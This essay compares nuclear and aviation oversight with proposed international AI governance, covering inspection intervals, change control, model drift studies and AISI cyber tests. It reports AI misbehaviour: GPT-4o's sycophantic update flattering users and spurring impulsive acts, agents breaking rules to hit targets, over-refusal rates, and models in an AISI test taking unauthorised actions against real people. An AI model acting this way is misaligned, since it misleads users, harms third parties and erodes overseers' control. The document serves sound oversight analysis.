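War makes Iran an extreme case, but Iran had already dismantled much of the monitoring in 2021 and 2022, before any of these attacks. Continuous monitoring lasts only as long as the state allows it. Its advantage over periodic inspection here is that an overseer can see at once when a live data feed stops, whereas a state that cheats between scheduled visits can look compliant for weeks. A stopped feed would be a useful warning to an AI agency only if governments had agreed beforehand on the response, such as suspending the model until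 the feed resumed.

### What carries over to AI

Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* during the bombing of Iran. He favours an international agency with access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality. But he observed that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, and the war happened anyway. An agency can establish that a state or developer has broken a rule, but governments still have to decide how to respond.

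Brundage also applied the idea of breakout time to AI. He thought some very specific but important changes might take hours, minutes or even seconds, although the most dangerous activities might take months. One change he expected to be hard to track was a company disabling a critical safety feature because it slowed an effort to automate AI research.

If a dangerous change takes an hour, inspectors on scheduled visits cannot catch it in time. An agency would need automatic alarms or a rule against making the change without outside consent. Training a new frontier model takes much longer, so monthly checks might be enough to notice it. An AI agency would therefore need its own table of conversion times, with separate entries for loosening a filter, fine-tuning a model and training a new one. The IAEA's estimated conversion time for metal still fits what Los Alamos managed in 1945, but AI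 developers keep finding faster ways to train models, so the agency would have to revise its table often.

Nuclear technology can change quickly too. According to Miller, a centrifuge plant that switches to making highly enriched uranium can reach full production within hours. The plant must then run long enough to accumulate material for a bomb, which gives inspectors more time. With a hosted AI model there may be no such delay, because once the developer removes a filter, the next user can receive a dangerous answer that the filter would have blocked.

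Brundage was more optimistic about hardware. He argued that computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there is only one TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of most advanced chips, and only one ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines are essential for making them, while nine countries have nuclear weapons. This comparison is uneven because it sets suppliers of AI hardware against owners of nuclear weapons. Counting the firms able to supply enrichment equipment would be fairer. Still, with so few suppliers, an agency has an obvious place to start counting chips. Brundage expected that tracking the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models would be feasible, but that tracking the top hundred would be much harder.

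Counting works less well for the models themselves. Nuclear accounting can expose a theft because the stolen material is missing from the store. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the inventory still balances. An agency could use IAEA-style accounts to look for missing chips, but to protect weights it would have to monitor who has access to them and what data leaves the building.

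Tests of AI models also lack an equivalent of the significant quantity. An inspector can weigh plutonium and state the likely error. An evaluator who fails to get dangerous help from a model has not proved that the model cannot give it, because a better prompt, a new tool or more computing power might elicit it. This is a serious objection to certifying a model as safe.

The IAEA has a milder form of the same problem, since it cannot prove that a country has no secret plant. Its most favourable conclusion rests on finding "no indications" of diversion or undeclared activity after weighing all the information it has. An AI agency could word its findings as cautiously, but its conclusions would still be weaker. Nuclear inspectors know the physical steps a state must take to make a bomb and can look for signs of each one, whereas evaluators have no comparable list of everything a model might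 do.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI counterpart to each, avoiding the general argument about whether AI resembles nuclear technology. She then considered how technically complex each counterpart would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would support it and how soon it could start. The paper discusses three of the tools in detail.

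She rated a database of public information as the most feasible option. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags the items and ranks them by likely relevance, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the results. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI oversight without permission from any government or developer.

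Voluntary reporting came next, with a medium rating. Some states send the IAEA more information than their agreements require, or send it monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec suggested adding incident reports and detailed results from attempts to break a model's safeguards. She gave a low rating to compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware, modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that states submit. The inventories would need a central body with the power to demand them.

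Krawec's ratings measure how easy a tool would be to introduce, which is a poor guide to whether it would catch a change made after approval. A public database would record the release of a new model but would probably miss a quiet change to a filter. Voluntary reports depend on what the developer chooses to disclose, and a hardware inventory shows where chips are but not what they run. Seals, unattended instruments and compulsory notice of design changes come closer to catching changes after approval, but they depend much more on the developer's cooperation or on legal powers.

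More broadly, Krawec recommended combining public information, voluntary disclosures and outside measurements, as the IAEA does, so that each can expose errors in the others. In February 2026, the IAEA had satellite images showing regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Without a current declaration from Iran or access for inspectors, the agency could not tell from the images alone whether the uranium was still inside.

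## What aviation shows

ICAO audits states and does not certify aircraft or airlines, although people who call for an "ICAO for AI" often assume that it certifies aircraft and that an AI counterpart would therefore certify models. National authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), certify aircraft. These authorities have to keep up with every change to an aircraft's design, while ICAO only has to follow changes in the authorities.

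### How regulators handle changes to an aircraft

A new aircraft design first needs a type certificate. To get one, the manufacturer shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets the regulator's rules. This process usually takes years. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

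A type certificate does not allow the manufacturer to alter the design freely. American and European rules classify changes as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that matters for safe flight. All other changes are major and need fuller scrutiny and approval. If a change is so extensive that the regulator would have to examine almost the whole aircraft again, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate.

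Regulators also act on faults that appear in service. If a dangerous defect found in one aircraft is likely to exist in others of the same type, the regulator issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or modify them by a deadline. After the deadline, airlines may not fly an affected aircraft until the required work is done.

No regulator has enough engineers to examine every change itself. In Europe, a manufacturer whose staff and procedures satisfy EASA can become an approved design organisation, which may classify its own changes and approve the minor ones. The FAA has a similar scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, in which some of the manufacturer's employees check designs on the FAA's behalf.

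Much of this system could work for AI. The equivalent of a type certificate would be approval of one tested version of a model. AI would hardly need an equivalent of the certificates for individual aircraft, because copies of a file are identical and an inspector only has to confirm which version is running. Mandatory fixes would suit hosted models but would achieve little for models whose weights have been published.

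Sorting minor changes from major ones would be much harder for AI than for aircraft. An engineer can calculate how a heavier engine affects an aircraft's balance, but nobody can calculate how another month of training will affect a model's ability to plan a cyberattack. A regulator could safely treat a new screen layout as minor, but could rarely treat a change to the weights that way until somebody had tested the result.

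### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the original Boeing 737 in 1967. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, which had larger engines, it applied to amend the existing type certificate instead of seeking a new one. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. Preliminary findings from the House Transportation Committee (2020) cite the official data sheet for the certificate, which had by then reached its 58th revision.

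Treating the MAX as a derivative let Boeing meet some older standards instead of current ones. American rules generally require a significantly changed aircraft to meet current standards, with exceptions for parts the change does not affect and for cases where compliance would be impractical. Boeing obtained an exception to keep an older system for alerting pilots to faults.

The new engines tended to push the aircraft's nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. At first, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed signals from two kinds of sensor and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and allowed a single sensor to trigger it. The safety assessment that Boeing gave the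 FAA still described the weaker version.

House investigators found that Boeing had not told the FAA about critical changes to MCAS and had presented it as a modification to an existing system, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The investigators' report, as quoted by Good Morning America, says Boeing played down how new MCAS was to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training.

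In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA issued an emergency directive that told airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way and killed 157 people (both death tolls are from JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed two days later.

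The MAX is an unusual case of an outdated certificate, because the crucial change to MCAS came before the FAA approved the plane and the evidence was already out of date on the day of approval. Frequent inspections afterwards would not have helped much if the inspectors had started from the same assessment. The FAA needed a rule that any change to MCAS voided the assessment until Boeing had redone it. AI developers can easily create the same gap by testing a model in March, training it further in April and releasing it in May with March's results.

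Derivative models pose a similar problem. A developer that fine-tunes an approved model may argue that most of the old test results still apply. That is sometimes true, but a regulator should ask for evidence, because a small amount of training can remove a safeguard that the original results depended on.

### What went wrong with delegation

The House Transportation Committee's report, written by its Democratic majority staff, blamed the 737 MAX crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The report also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

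Critics said that delegating checks to Boeing's employees had created a conflict of interest. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, told Congress that the system was not broken but could improve. A 2019 review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted, so the FAA's specialists saw it in fragments. The review recommended that regulators judge each change by its effect on the whole aircraft.

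That advice suits AI well, because changes that look minor to separate reviewers may matter in combination. If one reviewer approves giving a model a web browser and another approves loosening a filter, the two changes together may let the model do something that neither reviewer considered.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. For critical design features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the safety findings. Manufacturers must also disclose any new information or design change that would materially alter what they have already told the FAA. An expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported in 2024 that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against these employees, but that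 retaliation was still possible because the company influenced their pay.

An AI regulator would probably have to delegate too, because developers understand their own models best and change them often. The MAX is a good reason to have someone other than the developer classify changes, or at least to check a random sample of the developer's decisions. Boeing had a commercial reason to call MCAS a modification, and an AI developer would have a similar reason to call an update minor.

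The FAA required several design changes before the MAX could carry passengers again, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*. U.S. airlines could not fly it for 20 months. EASA carried out its own review rather than simply accept the FAA's conclusion.

### Why ICAO gave up its six-year cycle

ICAO launched its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) in January 1999, amid widespread concern about weak national oversight. The first audits covered personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. In 2005 ICAO extended the programme to all its safety-related standards and began a six-year cycle of about 40 audits a year. Each state had to host at least one audit during the cycle.

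*The USOAP Evolved* (ICAO Journal, 2010) says that in the third year of the audit cycle, delegates to the 2007 Assembly, ICAO's meeting of all members, already wanted more frequent monitoring. ICAO described the existing audits as a "snap-shot".

The cycle also gave every state equal attention, whatever its risks. *A New Approach* (Donoghue, 2010) reported that states with low audit scores tended to be in the regions with the worst safety records. This link suggests that the audits measured something relevant, and it made equal treatment hard to defend. It does not prove that weak oversight caused the accidents, since poorer states may have both weak regulators and worse airports. ICAO was most alarmed by states with low scores, many accidents and rapidly growing air traffic, yet the cycle gave them no more visits than it gave the safest states.

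Auditors also could not go back to see whether a state had fixed its problems. Henry Gourdji, who ran the audit section, told Donoghue that ICAO could not return for six years even if it had the staff. The audit was the same each time, with about 900 questions.

After a two-year transition, ICAO fully launched the Continuous Monitoring Approach (CMA) in January 2013. States now use an online system to assess themselves against the audit questions, describe their aviation activity and report progress on correcting faults. ICAO combines this with information from its regional offices and outside bodies to decide which states to visit. It can still conduct a full audit, or it can examine a single area, send a team to verify that a state has fixed earlier problems, or check documents remotely. If something looks wrong, ICAO can send the state a mandatory request for information.

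Smaller states worried that the new system would overwhelm them. At a conference in March 2010, several delegations called the two-year transition too rushed, and some suggested six years. Gourdji thought some of the concern arose because states were confusing the new system with a separate safety programme they were introducing at the time. The conference asked for regular progress reports and for extra time if states fell behind.

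Some of the worry was justified. A later expert review, in ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*, found that the system placed a heavy administrative load on states. In some states, one official did the work alone, and some states lacked a permanent internet connection. The reviewers proposed offline tools and fewer questions. An AI agency that demands constant data could exclude poorer states in the same way, although few of them are likely to host frontier developers soon.

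### What continuous monitoring has achieved

ICAO scores each state by the share of applicable audit questions that it answers satisfactorily. Across 159 states, the average rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. ICAO (2025), a paper for the organization's 2025 Assembly, gives the 2024 average as 67.71%. By either figure, progress has been slow, and it has also been uneven.

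| What ICAO assesses | Average score in 2014 (%) | Average score in 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Organisation of the authorities | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance and tools for staff | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
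| Resolution of safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Scores for setting up a system of oversight (the first five rows) rose by almost 10 points on average, while scores for using it (the last three) rose by less than four. States have found it easier to write rules and hire people than to watch airlines and make them correct faults. Nearly half of audited states still have no formal surveillance programme for airlines or repair firms.

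ICAO's report also shows how quickly an audit result can go out of date. Of 89 repeat audits, 50 raised the state's score, by about 21 points on average, and 39 lowered it, by about 15. The average change in either direction was about 18 points, three times the rise in the global average over ten years. Some of the change may reflect different questions or auditors. Even so, a score that is several years old is weak evidence of how well a state oversees aviation today.

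Continuous monitoring has meant far fewer full audits. ICAO carried out 46 audits between 2013 and 2017, or about nine a year, compared with 40 a year under the old cycle. Between 2022 and 2024 it carried out 36 full audits. At that rate, auditing all 193 members once would take 16 years. The Brief's *Namibia passes aviation audit, exceeds regional, global average* (2024) reports that Namibia had waited since 2016 for its latest audit, longer than the old cycle would have allowed.

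ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025) explains that the organisation does not validate the data that states submit through the monitoring modules. It uses the data to choose and prepare its visits. Having fewer audits matters more when the information between them is unvalidated. The approach is closer to risk-based inspection with self-reporting between visits than to continuous oversight.

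Return visits are an improvement because they let ICAO recognise a state's progress sooner. Nigeria scored 70.12% in a 2023 audit and 91.45% after a follow-up mission in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. Under the old cycle, it might have waited until 2029 for that recognition. However, follow-up missions are biased because they concentrate on known problems and can easily miss new ones. Full audits between 2013 and 2017 lowered scores in 27 cases and raised them in 17. The expert reviewers therefore suggested visits of a day or two to recheck questions that a state had previously passed. An AI agency should do the same, because a regulator that passed last year may have lost its best engineers since.

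States can also delay their audits. They postponed ten safety activities between 2022 and 2024, and asked to postpone about 30% of the audits in ICAO's parallel security programme. Late requests often left ICAO too little time to prepare an audit of another state instead, so it carried out fewer audits. ICAO can respond to a postponement with a mandatory request for information and, if appropriate, declare a significant safety concern, its most serious warning. At the end of 2024, nine of these warnings remained unresolved in six states, including Russia.

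Shortages of money and staff also limit the programme. ICAO's budget has had no nominal growth, experienced staff are retiring, and the programme relies on experts lent by states. It had 114 auditors on its roster at the end of 2024. An AI agency would find staffing even harder, because it would compete with AI companies for the same people.

ICAO's members disagree about what should guide its audits. New Zealand, Australia and Canada argued in a 2025 paper to ICAO that the audits were still too prescriptive and should be guided more by risks and outcomes. South Africa argued in *Safety Data and Information from External Stakeholders in Support of USOAP CMA* (2025) that ICAO should judge a state's oversight only by ICAO's own audits. It objected that some outside data come from programmes that don't cover every state, such as European inspections of foreign airlines. This is a fair objection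 to using the data to rank states, but a weak reason to ignore a warning about a particular state. Peytchev and Shin (2025) report in *USOAP Insight* that the Assembly told ICAO that autumn to make the programme more evidence-based and to keep sharing information with other audit bodies.

### Certifying states for AI

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would use ICAO's state-level approach for AI and back it with trade restrictions. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggested in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the arrangement and others could join later.

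In Trager and colleagues' version, a certified state would license large AI models, the firms that train them and large data centres. Their example thresholds were 10²⁴ calculations for training a model and 1,000 specialised chips for a data centre. Developers would send their plans to the national regulator before training. The regulator would control access to the finished model and could require security measures against theft or unauthorised fine-tuning. The organisation would assess whether the state had adopted the rules and could reliably enforce them.

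They also proposed a way to get states to enforce the trade restrictions. International penalties often fail because each state would rather leave the cost of imposing them to others. A state could therefore obtain a certificate only by writing the restrictions into its own law. Enforcement would then happen by default, and a government would have to make a political effort to stop it. The weakness is that if a few large markets left, they could set off a chain of further departures.

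At the international level, the scheme works well with frequent updates because a state's certificate does not depend on any one version of a model. The number of states is also manageable. A dozen full audits a year is far too few for ICAO's 193 members, but it would let an AI agency audit each of six states with leading developers twice a year.

The national regulator would still have to judge every important change to a model. The FAA had decades of experience and a mature rulebook, and the aircraft it reviewed took years to develop, yet it missed the change to MCAS. An AI regulator would start with less experience and face changes every week. An audit like ICAO's might not reveal the regulator's mistakes, because a state can have a sound procedure for approving changes and apply it badly in a particular case.

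An AI agency could reduce this risk by auditing decisions as well as procedures. On each visit, it could pick 20 recent model updates at random and examine how the regulator classified them, what evidence the regulator saw and how long it took. These audits would expose a regulator that accepts whatever developers tell it. They would also require access to commercially sensitive files, which states with leading developers hope to avoid granting.

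New standards also have to reach national regulators quickly. Trager and colleagues considered rapid updates essential, and expected to adjust their computing threshold as training became more efficient. In aviation, a third of ICAO's members still struggle to set up procedures for amending their laws or regulations in time to match its standards. When ICAO revised its audit questions in 2024, it gave states more than eight months to prepare. A frontier developer might release several new models in that time. An AI agency could put duties that change slowly in national law, and test methods in technical annexes that regulators must adopt within weeks.

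Trager and colleagues acknowledged that the organisation would set the standards in those annexes best if it knew how developers build their most advanced models, but that this knowledge could then leak to other states or firms. National supervision does not fully solve this problem. Some standards, such as tests for bias, need little secret knowledge, but tests for the most dangerous abilities may need much more.

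The trade penalty may also be too blunt for the states that matter most. Other countries can bar the airlines of a small state with weak oversight while harming themselves little. Refusing all AI products from the United States or China would hurt the countries that imposed the ban, so both governments might doubt that anyone would do it. Aviation authorities have also used narrower sanctions. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from one Egyptian airport after a Russian airliner crashed in Sinai, and in 2019 regulators around the world grounded one type of aircraft without cutting off American aviation. Members of an AI agency could similarly suspend a single hosted model until its national regulator had examined a disputed change.

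## What measurements and incidents show about AI models after approval

The best interval between inspections depends on how often a developer makes a dangerous change, which nobody has measured. Researchers have measured how long a test result stays true, which is easier. They test a model, then repeat the test weeks or months later on the same model or its successor.

### A fairness audit, one year later

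New York City requires employers that use AI in hiring to commission an independent bias audit, and accepts the result as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether such results stay valid that long. The study simulated a venture capital fund in which a language model reads a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decides whether to invest and how much.

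Facchini kept the pitch fixed and varied the founder's name and university. The names signalled gender and one of six origins, such as French, Han Chinese or Roma. Half the founders had attended an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua), and the other half a less prestigious one in the same countries. This produced 216 profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times.

The first audit, in September 2025, covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. A year later, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way. Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the hosting service had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the channel Facchini used. The second audit therefore covered GPT-4.1, the successors to all four models, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A third audit followed five weeks later, with five extra pitches. The models made 248,400 decisions across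 the three audits.

GPT-4.1 offers the cleanest comparison because Facchini used the same prompt and requested the same dated version each time. The table shows how much some characteristics raised or lowered the amounts it invested, in standard deviations (a measure of their typical spread). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Founder's characteristic | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
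|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with American | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Elite graduates received about €17,000 more than other founders in 2025 and about €13,000 more in 2026. The advantage of French names disappeared. Most of these effects changed much less in the five weeks after September 2026 than in the year before, so random variation is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

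The evidence is stronger for the overall pattern than for any single effect. If nothing had changed, a difference this large across all nine effects Facchini measured would arise by chance about once in 200 audits. But the study used only 36 names, and no individual change was statistically significant after Facchini adjusted for that and for the number of comparisons. The 2025 records also don't confirm which model answered.

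The successors differed from the older models in all four pairs, although three of those comparisons also span a year. Among founders who got funding, DeepSeek's old model gave elite graduates about €30,000 more than the rest, and its new one gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who compared only these amounts would have reported an improvement, but the gap in how often the model funded the two groups grew from 7 to 33 percentage points.

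The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Every model favoured elite graduates on every date, and in October the preference was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. Facchini therefore suggests auditing whole classes of models, because a shared bias will remain after any one model is retired. Such audits would probably work less well for dangerous abilities, which can differ sharply between a model and its successor.

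Three of the six models in the September 2026 audit, GPT-4.1 and the new DeepSeek and Mistral models, showed no reliable change when Facchini repeated the tests five weeks later, in October. Claude's preference for elite graduates rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under the same version name. The preference of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol halved, but Facchini attributed this to instability because it had varied about as much within a single day's run. Google had replaced the sixth model by then. Because Facchini repeated each test only once, even Claude's change may be noise.

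### What should trigger a new audit

Facchini would replace the yearly audit date with triggers. A new audit would be due when a provider announces that it will retire a model or redirect its requests to another, or when the technical fingerprint attached to a model's answers changes. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google recorded the switch in its online changelog, but customers could not see it in the model's answers.

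Providers' stated notice periods for generally available models range from none to six months, and no contract Facchini examined guarantees that a model will stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice of a model's retirement when their policies specified six, although OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons.

Such triggers would probably have missed the change in GPT-4.1, because no provider announced one. OpenAI does say it alters its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that can affect a model's output. Anthropic promises to keep its dated model versions fixed, but not their safety filters or default settings. In July 2026 it relaunched Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new filter. Facchini therefore also advises organisations to continuously check the models they use.

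### Other tests on successive versions

Research on drift, meaning unplanned or unannounced change in a model's behaviour, began with ChatGPT. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences between the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. They also asked the same version the same questions twice, and the answers differed 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other. Any test for drift needs a baseline like this to distinguish an update from ordinary randomness.

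More recent studies have found changes within weeks. In 2026 Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They used a general model name that OpenAI can point to newer versions, so they may have tested two different models.

Dated versions are not fully stable either. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one dated version's behavior in June and August. One component of its bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The model had also begun to refuse two veterinary questions. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), an experiment with a dated version of GPT-4o produced a strong effect in all eight runs in May 2026 and no effect in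 eight runs in June. The paper attributes the difference to a silent update, which is plausible, but one experiment cannot show how common such updates are.

Many updates change little, at least on the tests researchers choose. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared generations of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models on prompts about demographic groups. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the rate of needless refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, and the rate of harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. Qwen's rates were similarly steady. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual trial of several versions of Claude, found that code for databases and logins remained stable, but tasks requiring a strict data format often went wrong after an update.

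Safety can also improve or worsen from one version of a model to the next. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product lines in the same 40 scenarios, in which an AI agent might break a rule to reach its target. The violation rate fell in five product lines and rose in four, most clearly in Grok and GPT. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a successor is at least as safe as the model it approved.

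*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused far fewer requests than their predecessors. They may have become more willing to help with harmful requests, or they may have stopped refusing harmless ones. An overseer cannot tell which from refusal counts alone, so it should examine the models' answers when refusal rates shift suddenly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

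An update can pass every current test and still be faulty. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that flattered them excessively, a fault known as sycophancy. Its replies also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

OpenAI updates its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. This change and others in the update had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check. Reviewers of the Boeing 737 MAX similarly found that nobody had assessed MCAS as a whole.

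Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called that decision wrong.

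OpenAI identified the problem after two days of user feedback and monitoring. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week, so a quarterly inspection would probably have missed it, and inspectors who arrived in time would also have missed it if they had used the same tests as OpenAI.

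OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the measurements look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. Volunteers would try some models before launch.

OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later promised to announce even subtle updates. This is a strong argument against letting developers report only the changes they consider important. But the case cannot show how often faulty updates get through, because users notice flattery more easily than most other faults.

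### Eight months of simulated cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built simulated company networks for the models to attack without human help. Its results show that models' performance on these tests can change a lot within one inspection year.

| Results published | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
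| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

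Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to completely take over a test network called The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI estimated that the 32-step attack would take a human 20 hours. The network was small and weakly defended, nobody was watching for intruders, and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty.

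The May results are the most relevant to the Monday-and-Friday objection because they came from a newer version of the same model, which an approval naming only "Claude Mythos Preview" would also have covered. The rise from three successes in ten to six could easily be chance, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concluded that large jumps in capability do not always require a new model release.

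Zero Energy was much harder, with stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no weak route that AISI had planted for models to find. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, from 10 to 13 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's successful attacks had a median cost of $168 and a median length of 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt. An annual inspection in July would have examined Sol, but OpenAI had released two far stronger models by mid-November.

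AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were off during these tests, so the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team defended the network and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. It also reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. Because Zero Energy is a different network from The Last Ones, the April and December success rates are not directly comparable as measures of progress.

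In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on identical tests of attacks against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

Developers can tighten a model's safeguards as its abilities grow, so a more capable model is not necessarily more dangerous to the public. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around these safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Fewer attempts succeed against Astra, but an attacker who does succeed gets a more capable tool. An overseer therefore has to retest ability and safeguards separately.

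Forecasts of progress have also gone out of date. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long human experts would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which means almost a sixfold increase each year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. An agency that had based its inspection interval on the November estimate would have needed to revise it within three months.

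Tests also become less useful as models improve, because once every leading model passes a test, repeating it doesn't show which of them is more dangerous. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it.

In 2026 AISI found that two recent models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If an ability appears in a hosted model just after an annual inspection, it may therefore appear before the next inspection in a model with published weights, which nobody can withdraw.

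### Incidents before and outside public release

OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", includes the ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for the model, and strengthened its security controls. Approval at public release would not have covered the time before release.

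An evaluation by AISI caused one of the most serious incidents of 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges in 122 runs. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

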